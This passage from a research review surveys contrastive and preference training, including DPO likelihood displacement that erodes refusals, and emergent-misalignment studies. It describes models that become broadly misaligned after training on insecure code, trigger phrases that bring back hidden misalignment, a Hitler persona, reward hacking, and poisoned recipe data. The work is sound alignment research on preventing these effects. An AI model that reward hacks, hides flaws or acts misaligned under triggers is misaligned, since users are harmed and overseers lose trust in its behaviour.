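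None of the 22 tested models that represent pictures and captions separately, as CLIP does, beat chance, and the best scored 13.9%. NegCLIP scored 7.0%, compared with 4.4% for the version of CLIP it started from, so training on swapped captions helped only slightly. Scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4% when an edit changed one object's colour, but 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less when an edit swapped the colours of two objects.

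Delisle and Perona conclude that the models systematically favour the wrong assignment of colours. But a model that was nearly insensitive to the swap would also score near zero, because the same caption would get the higher score with both pictures. This second explanation seems plausible, since CLIP's representations of an original picture and its edited version had an average cosine similarity of 0.986.

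*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP's image and text representations each preserve which property belongs to which object, but that this information is lost when CLIP matches pictures to text. AI systems that compare the candidates directly can do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 42.5% on a sample of 200 CompoSET pairs.

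Some recent papers use other training signals. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports an average gain of 8.3% over CLIP on SugarCrepe, with smaller gains for properties than for relations. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) claims that concept-centred training can replace hard negatives.

### Preferred and rejected responses

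Developers train language models with a related contrast. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

L = −log σ(λ[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), π is the probability that the model gives a response, π₀ is the probability before DPO, and λ sets the strength of the contrast. This has the same form as InfoNCE with a single negative, with a response's change in log-probability in place of its similarity to an anchor.

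The loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.5 to 0.05, and the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.0004. The preferred response is now 125 times as likely as the rejected one instead of 1.25 times, so the loss has fallen. But responses outside the pair now have almost 95% of the probability.

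In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. In other cases the displacement was harmless, for instance when probability moved from "Yes" to "yes".

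The reason lies in the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred word is pushed down more when its vector W₊ is more closely aligned with the rejected word's vector W₋. Each other word z changes in log-probability in proportion to

W_z · (W₊ − W₋),

plus an amount that is the same for all of them. For a simple illustration, give each word one number for how strongly it denies something and another for how emphatic it is. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1), "Nope" (1, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 0). Then W₊ − W₋ is (−0.5, −1), and the product is −0.5 for "Nope" and +0.5 for "Yes". "Never" is the stronger denial, so the contrast favours weaker denial, and "Yes" gains on "Nope".

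For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the model's internal representations across the preferred and rejected responses:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

Across models trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, higher scores always went with more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement. The effect depends on how similar the two responses are in the model's representation, so a pair whose wording makes it look like a near miss is not necessarily a problem.

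The same effect undermined safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe prompts. They had each model write two responses to each prompt, and marked refusals as preferred. When both responses were of the same type, another model chose the better one. Both were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

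When both responses in a pair are refusals, the pair teaches some other difference between them, so it isn't a near miss for refusal. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less.

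Filtering can also discard useful contrasts. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may be a near miss that differs from the right one in a single step, and the model may represent the two in nearly the same way. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that hard-to-distinguish pairs still help if developers train on them differently. In its comparison on a general preference dataset, keeping 50% of the pairs by CHES score gave worse results than keeping 90%.

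Other recent fixes change the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few words or word fragments whose probability drops sharply, and adds a term to the loss to reduce it. *ACPO* (2026), for models that also process images, keeps the preferred response comparatively steady and applies most of the pressure to the rejected one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a different loss to resist displacement. These changes can protect the preferred response, but a pair of refusals still contains no example of the behaviour the developer wants to rule out.

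### When contrastive training recovers separate concepts

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, prove that a suitable collection of datasets determines a set of concepts almost completely. They assume that a hidden vector Z produces each example through a function f, and that each simple concept is a direction a, with its level given by a·Z. One dataset is a general collection. Each of the others selects examples for having roughly a chosen level b of one or more concepts. Selecting for one concept changes the distribution p of the hidden vectors to

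p_C(Z) ∝ p(Z) q(b − a·Z),

where q describes how imprecise the selection is.

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The function f is smooth, and different hidden vectors always produce different examples.
2. No concept's direction is a combination of the others, and each concept is used to select at least one dataset.
3. The imprecision q follows a bell curve.
4. The datasets select for sufficiently varied combinations and levels of the concepts. For n concepts this takes at least n + 2 datasets, including the general collection.
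5. For any two concepts, some dataset selects for the first but not the second, and another selects for the second but not the first.

Four datasets could be enough for insecure code and malice: a general collection, one selected for insecure code, one selected for malice, and one selected for both at different levels from the other two. If every dataset except the general collection were selected for both properties together, the fifth assumption would fail.

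Under these assumptions, any model of this form that fits the datasets perfectly must measure the same concepts, apart from their order, scale and zero point. The concepts can be correlated in the general collection, so even if a dataset selected for insecure code contained mostly malicious examples, comparing it with the general collection would still reveal what the selection changed. But the theorem assumes that the distributions are known exactly. With limited data, it is hard to estimate how often rare combinations of concepts occur, so near misses would presumably still help.

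Rajendran and colleagues tested the theory by training a network to distinguish each selected dataset from the general one. The network's last layer had the form the theory predicts for this task. On artificial data with two to four concepts and up to eight hidden dimensions, the recovered values had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. They didn't train a language model this way. In a separate experiment on truthfulness, they assumed that the language model LLaMA had already learned a direction for truth.

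## Fine-tuning experiments that vary the stated purpose

Rajendran and colleagues' theorem requires a dataset selected for insecure code but not for malice. Betley and colleagues (2025) built something close to this, a dataset in which users ask for flawed code and give a good reason. They trained separate models on this dataset and on the unexplained insecure code, so no model was trained on both.

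### Three sets of code

The original insecure-code set has 6,000 requests for Python code, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The answers contain security flaws that the assistant doesn't mention. In an example from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the user asks for a script that fetches alerts from approved web addresses. The assistant's pattern for approved addresses contains a full stop, which in such patterns matches any character. An attacker could register a lookalike address with a hyphen in place of the full stop, and the script would trust it.

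Betley and colleagues compared this set with two controls. The table shows what changed in each control and what Dubiński and colleagues report about the results.

| Training set | User's message | Assistant's answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding request | Insecure code, no warning | 20% of GPT-4o's answers |
| Secure | The same request | Secure code | None to speak of |
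| Educational | Request for insecure code, with a legitimate reason | The same insecure code | None to speak of |

The 20% rose to 65% when the test questions resembled coding tasks.

To explain the difference, Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant could plausibly write flawed code for a class, so a model can learn to produce it without becoming malicious.

Unlike the ordinary messages, however, the educational ones both give a legitimate purpose and ask for the flaw, so the assistant is no longer hiding it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code worsened GPT-4o's results by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on a general alignment test. The tests aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4o may have learned the hidden flaw mainly as a kind of deception. The educational request removes both deception and malice, so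 the control can't show which of them the model had associated with insecure code.

The educational set also contains no ordinary coding requests. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained only on this set wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original set. They had apparently learned to write insecure code in general rather than only for teachers. To teach that distinction, a developer would need a single training set in which a request that states the educational purpose gets insecure code and the same request without it gets secure code. None of the three sets contains such pairs.

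### A classroom prompt

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then asked the models eight open-ended questions, both as plain questions and inside a message that resembled the educational set. The message opened with "I'm preparing materials for my class" and ended with a note that the answer was for legitimate purposes only and would contain no intentional errors.

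GPT-4.1 trained on the educational set gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the classroom message, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned across seven training runs. Asked about gender roles, it wrote that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the message. For GPT-4o trained on the educational set, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned with the classroom message and 0.4% with a coding template, so the same data don't have this effect on every model.

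The classroom message was the setting that brought out GPT-4.1's misalignment. It should have been one of the safest if the model had learned that a teacher's purpose makes insecure code innocent. The training set had tied the classroom wording to insecure code, and the model apparently learned some malice along with that association. The message combined several cues, including a placeholder like those in the coding tasks, so the 7.1% result doesn't show which cue mattered. When Tan and colleagues used only the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the fine-tuned model also gave a small share of misaligned answers, while the model before fine-tuning gave none.

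Dubiński and colleagues think fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour in general and also teaches behaviour tied to particular features of the prompt, such as a code template or a mention of a class. Training prompts that give a good reason for the trained behaviour may prevent most of the general shift but leave the behaviour tied to those features in place.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

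The reasons given in the educational set vary from one example to the next, whereas inoculation prompting usually uses one fixed request for the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues developed inoculation prompting at the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*), and the two groups agreed on a name when they discovered the overlap.

In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems where every answer was both in Spanish and in capital letters, so the answers did not show which property the model should keep. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the examples began with a request for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

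The next table gives results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. All the test prompts began with "You are a helpful assistant."

| Sentence added in training | Capitalised English | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 35% | 4% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 100% |

The model in the first row had learned both properties together. The properties were separated much less completely in the second row than in the third, but the second row's 35% rose to 75% when the researchers added "Be concise." to the test prompt.

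The training set contains no near misses, which for this data would be answers in capitalised English. The missing information comes from what the model has already learned about the added sentence. To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers to prompts that included "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same sentence did not stop the model from answering in German as Bob.

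Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the request makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. A choice between Spanish and English illustrates the idea. Let z be the model's score for Spanish, so that the probability of Spanish is

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training on a Spanish answer minimises −log p, which pushes z upwards with strength 1 − p. If the request raises p from 0.01 to 0.95, the strength of this push falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so training reinforces them as strongly as before.

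The same method works on insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained with prompts that began "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave almost no misaligned answers when tested without that sentence, although it still wrote insecure code. The educational control also prevented most of the general misalignment, even though the teacher's request gave the code an innocent purpose. Both kinds of prompt make insecure code more likely before training starts. The educational control could therefore have worked even if the model didn't understand that the purpose was legitimate.

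### How much the wording matters

Tan and colleagues also tried a prompt that closely resembled a working one but said that users often ask for code, without mentioning errors. Neither that prompt nor a meaningless string reduced misalignment. Small changes to working prompts also mattered, as "You are malicious" brought misalignment close to zero while "You are evil" was much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues applied the method to a spurious feature. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 on data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern, and a model trained without an added instruction did badly on it. In the best case, telling the model in the training prompts to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. Giving the same instruction about food or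 shoe size helped much less.

In the restaurant experiment, the more strongly a sentence produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. In three other comparisons, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. This supports the idea that requesting the behaviour helps by making it expected. However, a developer has to know what the behaviour is to request it.

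Another experiment trained a small model on conversations in which the user proposes a correct answer to a mathematics problem and the assistant praises it. A model trained this way may learn to agree with wrong answers too. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this sycophancy, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was far less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake on a similar task. Suppressing agreement doesn't teach a model to correct mistakes, and a training set in which the user is always right has no examples of correction. A near-miss example would pair a wrong proposal with a polite correction.

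### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models could still become broadly misaligned under the prompt "You write secure code", which did not appear in training and describes the opposite of what the models had learned to do.

Dubiński and colleagues found more such prompts after training eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the evil-assistant sentence. These models gave misaligned answers when prompted with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" or "You are a direct, honest assistant", but GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning and models trained on secure code did not. Across the prompts the researchers tried, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

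The researchers also tested a training set that mixes 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions carry an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name with this instruction. The researchers then inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten almost never claimed to be Hitler when there was no system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation), but did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the claim back at substantial rates.

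Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers. With a different inoculation prompt, about a well-known twentieth-century person, the only remaining triggers were worded very similarly to that prompt.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for what effective triggers have in common. They trained two Qwen models on five sets of harmful advice with the evil-assistant sentence, then tested them with many system prompts. The smaller model's answers were misaligned 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original sentence.

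For each prompt, they recorded the model's representation just before it began to answer and measured how similar it was to the average representation of the training examples. They also used a separate model of meaning to measure how similar the prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. They did the same for models inoculated against capital letters. The table gives the rank correlation between each similarity measure and the strength of the trigger, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

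| Behaviour and model | Similarity inside the model | Similarity of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, Qwen 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, Qwen 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The capitals experiment included prompts that forbade capitals. Their wording resembles that of the inoculation prompt, which may be why the text measure did so badly. Kwon and colleagues also chose the layer at which the internal measure worked best, so its advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. Some of the prompts openly ask for bad advice, and a model that obeyed them would add to the correlation for misalignment. Still, the pattern resembles what Razin and colleagues found with pairs of responses, where similarity inside the model mattered but the number of edits to the text didn't.

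An invented word has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts for risky advice used a made-up token to describe the model's environment. The test prompts left the token out, but some contained "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation", which the models had generated as synonyms for it. On questions unlike the training data, these words raised the misalignment rate from 17% to 27–37%. Before the training on risky advice, the rate was 2% with or without them.

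### Explanation or trigger

These leaks suggest that the added sentence might work as a label. The model would learn to misbehave whenever the label is present, and any fixed sentence would have the same effect. If Tan and colleagues are right, the sentence also has to make the behaviour less surprising, so its meaning matters.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested tags unrelated to harm. The study fine-tuned three models on 1,247 bad answers to medical questions. Each question came with an instruction to put the reply between a start tag and an end tag, and each answer included the tags. The fine-tuning set contained no good answers.

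| Model | Without the tag instruction | With the tag instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

Training on the bad answers without tags had made 9.5% to 23.5% of answers misaligned. The tags therefore confined nearly all the misalignment to prompts that mentioned them. Adding untagged good medical answers to the training set made little difference.

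Saxena concludes that a model doesn't need a contrast between good and bad data to learn such a trigger. This holds for the fine-tuning set, but all three models had already learned to be helpful assistants from conversations that presumably lacked these tags, so their training as a whole contained the contrast.

In another run, the training prompts told Qwen to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck". After training, that instruction produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, and versions with "quacks", "walks" or "probably a duck" did so 15.0% to 23.8% of the time. Saxena takes this as evidence that the model had learned the meaning of the trigger rather than its exact words. But every version contains the word "duck", so a model that reacted to that word alone would give the same results. The differences between versions are also small. The percentages all fit a sample of 80 answers,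 in which case 17.5% would be 14 answers and 23.8% would be 19.

The tags contained misalignment less well when the training data were about finance. The three models gave misaligned answers 6.3% to 16.3% of the time without the instruction and 21.3% to 40.0% of the time with it. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are harder to confine because they occur throughout general knowledge.

A label can evidently contain misalignment without explaining it, since a remark about ducks doesn't explain bad medical advice. It isn't clear why the meaningless string in Tan and colleagues' experiment didn't contain misalignment too. Saxena's markers may have been easier to learn because they appeared in the answers as well as the prompts, but the models and training data also differed.

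Other evidence shows that the prompt's meaning also contributes to the effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts reduced misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%. Prompts that asked for the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts, and part of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If the prompt were only a trigger, including it during testing should have removed the protection.

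In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the unwanted behaviour expected during training without adding a sentence to the prompt. They first trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce that behaviour. They kept it attached and unchanged while they trained a second adapter on data that showed both wanted and unwanted behaviour. They then removed the first adapter and kept the second. The resulting models had fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than models trained with inoculation prompts, as one would expect if many of those triggers came from the prompt's wording. But the simplest version of the method lost more of the wanted behaviour, and versions that kept more of it had more triggers.

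In Riché and colleagues' test, the adapters also suppressed hate speech, which an inoculation prompt failed to do. A model trained to refuse hate speech won't produce it on request, so the prompt can't make hate speech expected. The adapters succeeded because they need only training examples of the behaviour.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

The experiments above trained models on fixed sets of answers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model may then learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

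MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that reward hacking could lead to broad misalignment. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, inoculation prompts reduced that misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production training environments, and the company has begun using the method to train Claude. The reduction was measured without the inoculation prompt, which is the most obvious trigger for the misalignment.

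Dubiński and colleagues tried to find out why inoculation had looked better in Anthropic's work than in theirs. They trained GPT-4.1 models to give false answers to 6,000 trivia questions. One group learned from answers that GPT-4.1 had written under the inoculation prompt, a setup closer to reinforcement learning. The other group learned from a different model's answers. When tested with the inoculation prompt, the first group gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the second. The first group gave no misaligned answers under similar or opposite prompts. However, training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B in the same way.

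Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before they answered. When Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on false answers with written reasoning, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. When they deleted the reasoning and left only the empty tags around it, misalignment was 6.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the model learning from the reasoning.

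Mallen, in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, notes that general inoculation prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones. One possible reason is that a model in reinforcement learning produces the bad behaviour under the general prompt, so the behaviour can't be very surprising under that prompt. Riché and colleagues note that, in reinforcement learning, a prompt that permits cheating can also lead the model to explore more ways to cheat.

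### Clean examples under ordinary prompts

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds examples without the request, which standard inoculation lacks. Its method, stratified inoculation, assumes that most training examples show a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together, and that the developer can identify a few that show only the wanted behaviour.

The mixed examples keep the inoculation prompt, while the clean ones get other prompts, including neutral sentences, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. The negations are near misses because they share much of the inoculation prompt's wording but call for a different answer. They are also the kind of prompt that had set off the Hitler persona.

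In the main experiments, 5% of the available examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training examples. In a run of 10,000 examples, 500 clean ones would appear five times each, alongside 7,500 mixed ones. The researchers ran six tests of the method.

| Model | Wanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | Introducing itself | Sycophancy |
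| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Answering in French | Capital letters |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Stating its confidence | Poetic style |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Adding historical context | Dangerous sports advice |
| OLMo 2 (32B) | Using technical terms | Harmful financial advice |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Giving advice that depends on conditions | Dangerous medical advice |

In all six tests, stratified inoculation led to less of the unwanted behaviour than standard inoculation did under prompts that didn't ask for it. This improvement extended to types of prompt that the models hadn't seen in training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. In the three tests with harmful advice, stratified inoculation also led to less emergent misalignment. Some unwanted behaviour still leaked into prompts that didn't ask for it, and models trained on a full set of clean examples leaked less.

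To test whether repeating clean examples was enough to explain these gains, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained matched models on the same examples, with the same repetitions and total amount of training, but put the inoculation prompt on every example. These models showed less leakage and kept more of the wanted behaviour than models trained with standard inoculation. Stratified inoculation did better still on both measures, and differed only in the prompt used with the clean examples.

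In a comparison without repetition, giving all the clean examples the same helpful-assistant prompt reduced average leakage, and varying the prompts reduced it further. But for the poetic style, the single prompt led to more leakage than inoculating everything. If every clean example has the same prompt, a model can learn to behave well only when it sees that prompt. With varied prompts, the most consistent difference between the two groups is the request for the unwanted behaviour.

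The clean examples also have to show the desired behaviour. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced the clean French answers with answers that were neither French nor in capitals, the model used barely more French than before fine-tuning.

The two kinds of sorting mistake affect leakage very differently. Dymkiewicz and colleagues swapped some clean answers for mixed ones while keeping their ordinary prompts, as if a filter had missed the unwanted behaviour. Leakage rose substantially because these examples taught the behaviour under prompts where the model was supposed to avoid it. With fivefold repetition, the model also trains on each mistake five times. The opposite mistake, a clean answer under the inoculation prompt, had little effect on leakage, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example. The mistakes in this test were random, whereas a real filter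 might keep missing the same subtle kind of harm, and the model could then learn that kind in particular.

Models trained this way still show the unwanted behaviour when a prompt asks for it. When the researchers replaced up to half of the mixed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the behaviour became less frequent under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share of mixed answers that remained. It was still substantial when half had been replaced.

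## Fine-tuning experiments that add good answers in the same context

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts that go with bad answers, while data mixing keeps those prompts and adds examples with good answers. The choice of examples matters because a model can use any feature that separates the good answers from the bad ones, including the subject of the conversation.

### A boundary around fish

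In the poisoned recipe experiment, a contrast of this kind taught the wrong boundary. Dubiński and colleagues had a language model list dishes with fish or seafood and dishes without either. For each dish, the model wrote a user's request, a safe recipe and a poisoned recipe with one dangerous ingredient or step, such as crushed oleander leaves in baked cod. They then built training sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisoned fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes for other food, such as cheese and potato pierogi.

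This procedure also produced near misses, which were safe recipes for the same fish dishes, but the researchers left them out of the mixed sets.

They tested the models on eight standard questions and a sea-themed version of each. Besides the bored traveller on a fishing trip, two other prompts brought out misalignment in GPT-4o trained on the 20% set. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when the user wanted guests for a seafood dinner party. With 100 answers sampled per question, 1.4% could be a single answer, but across the eight questions the sea-themed versions drew more misaligned answers than the ordinary ones at every share of poisoned recipes.

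Misaligned answers were therefore tied to talk of the sea in general, not just to requests for fish recipes. The separation was weaker in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes. The problem grew as the share of poisoned recipes rose.

### Insecure code mixed with chat

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original insecure code with ordinary chat. The good and bad recipes had the same form, but the chat differed from the code in subject, format and quality. The researchers tested the models with and without a coding prompt, which is a system prompt that tells the model to write its answer as a Python string inside a template.

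| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The models looked safe without the coding prompt, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, but with the prompt some misalignment appeared when only 5% were. Other reminders of programming also raised misalignment, including a template for a web application and, to a lesser extent, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

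Results varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On some questions, GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when fine-tuned with an intermediate share of insecure code than with a higher one. The researchers checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the difference was too large to be due to chance.

The cue can also be only distantly related to the harm. After the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of bad security advice and chat, the model looked aligned on the standard questions. Adding a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner brought the misalignment back.

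A developer can also add the good examples in a second round of fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* further trained a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code. After about 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned. However, after longer training, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 chat examples in the second round, after which GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. This is far less misalignment than mixing left, though the second round used more good examples than there were bad ones.

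### What generic examples achieve

Mixing in generic data works well on tests without cues and requires few extra examples. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of insecure code or bad advice, then repeated the training with 5% extra examples. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and each figure comes from one training run.

| Harmful training data | Nothing added | 5% chosen at random | 5% chosen by score |
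|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The random examples cut misalignment by an average of 87%, and the chosen ones by 94%. The models still gave bad advice within the domain as often as before. This was a goal of the experiment, because a company that offers fine-tuning wants customers to be able to change a model's behaviour in one area without changing it everywhere. Other defences interfered more with what the models were being trained to do. For example, a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions reduced the bad advice within the domain, and also kept the model from learning a harmless kind of arithmetic with swapped symbols.

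To choose examples, the researchers looked for answers that an aligned model finds likely and misaligned models find unlikely. For an example d, let L_a(d) be the aligned model's loss, which is the average of −log p over the word fragments of the answer, and let L_m(d) be the average loss of several misaligned models. The score is

s(d) = (L_m(d) − L_a(d)) / (L_a(d) + ε).

An answer with a loss of 1.0 for the aligned model and 1.5 for the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. The small constant ε prevents short answers from ranking highly just because their aligned loss is near zero. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, so the method doesn't require a developer to have seen the harmful data.

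Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Mixing in refusals made the models' other answers less coherent, so the researchers dropped any answer with "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" among its first ten words. In the security experiment, 26.1% of answers were incoherent when the added examples were random, compared with 14.9% when they came from the filtered selection.

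The score measures how strongly an answer distinguishes good models from bad ones. It does not measure whether the question resembles the harmful data, so a high-scoring example can still be a far miss.

Good examples from the same domain seem less effective, at least on ordinary questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that mixed secure with insecure code, or correct with subtly wrong health advice. Mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure or 25% of the health advice was wrong. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that general examples work better. One likely reason is that the good and bad same-domain examples answer the same kind of request, so the prompt doesn't indicate which kind of answer to give. The model can fit the data by behaving badly some of the time, and the data includes no ordinary conversations in which it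 behaves well.

### The dispute over mixing

Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing in carefully selected examples as the best current defence. Dubiński and colleagues warn that mixing can hide misalignment instead of removing it. Both can be right, because Kaczér and colleagues based their recommendation on questions without cues, while Dubiński and colleagues based their warning on questions with cues.

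The content of the added examples also matters, even when none of them shares the harmful data's context. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular tastes in art, which makes the model broadly misaligned. They added good examples, which made up as much as a third of the training data. Answers to questions about the model itself reduced misalignment more than ordinary instructions did. Combining these self-descriptions with an inoculation prompt worked better than either alone, and reduced misalignment under system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt. But they tested this on only one model and one dataset.

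*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) used the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to examine why some studies found that mixing in good examples works and others didn't. No single property of the added examples explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the tests. The standard questions are short, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment in both models. The study also found a region of the models' internal representations that predicted whether a set of good examples would help, and rewriting examples to fall in that region reduced misalignment.

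The evidence for conditional misalignment is harder to interpret because adding a cue changes both the length and the subject of a prompt. A fair test needs a comparison cue of about the same length on an unrelated subject.

### Borrowing a situation from the harmful data

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, include such a control. They treat conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation between the user's situation and the quality of the answer. In a set of bad security advice, every prompt is about security and every answer is bad, while the generic examples have other subjects and good answers. A model can therefore predict a bad answer from the situation alone, without taking account of what the user wants. Their method, ContextLift, supplies security situations with good answers:

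1. Take the opening sentences of a training prompt, stopping before the first one that contains a question mark or a phrase such as "how do I" or "please". Keep them if they contain 6 to 60 words.
2. Take an unrelated harmless question and its good answer from a general dataset.
3. Attach the borrowed sentences to the question, before it in 70% of cases and after it in the rest.
4. Leave the good answer unchanged, and train on both the new example and the original one.

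In one of the resulting prompts, the user is overwhelmed by security alerts on a laptop and asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from the film *Frozen*. The procedure doesn't need a second language model or any labels, and a developer can use it without knowing what the fine-tuning data is about or whether it is harmful.

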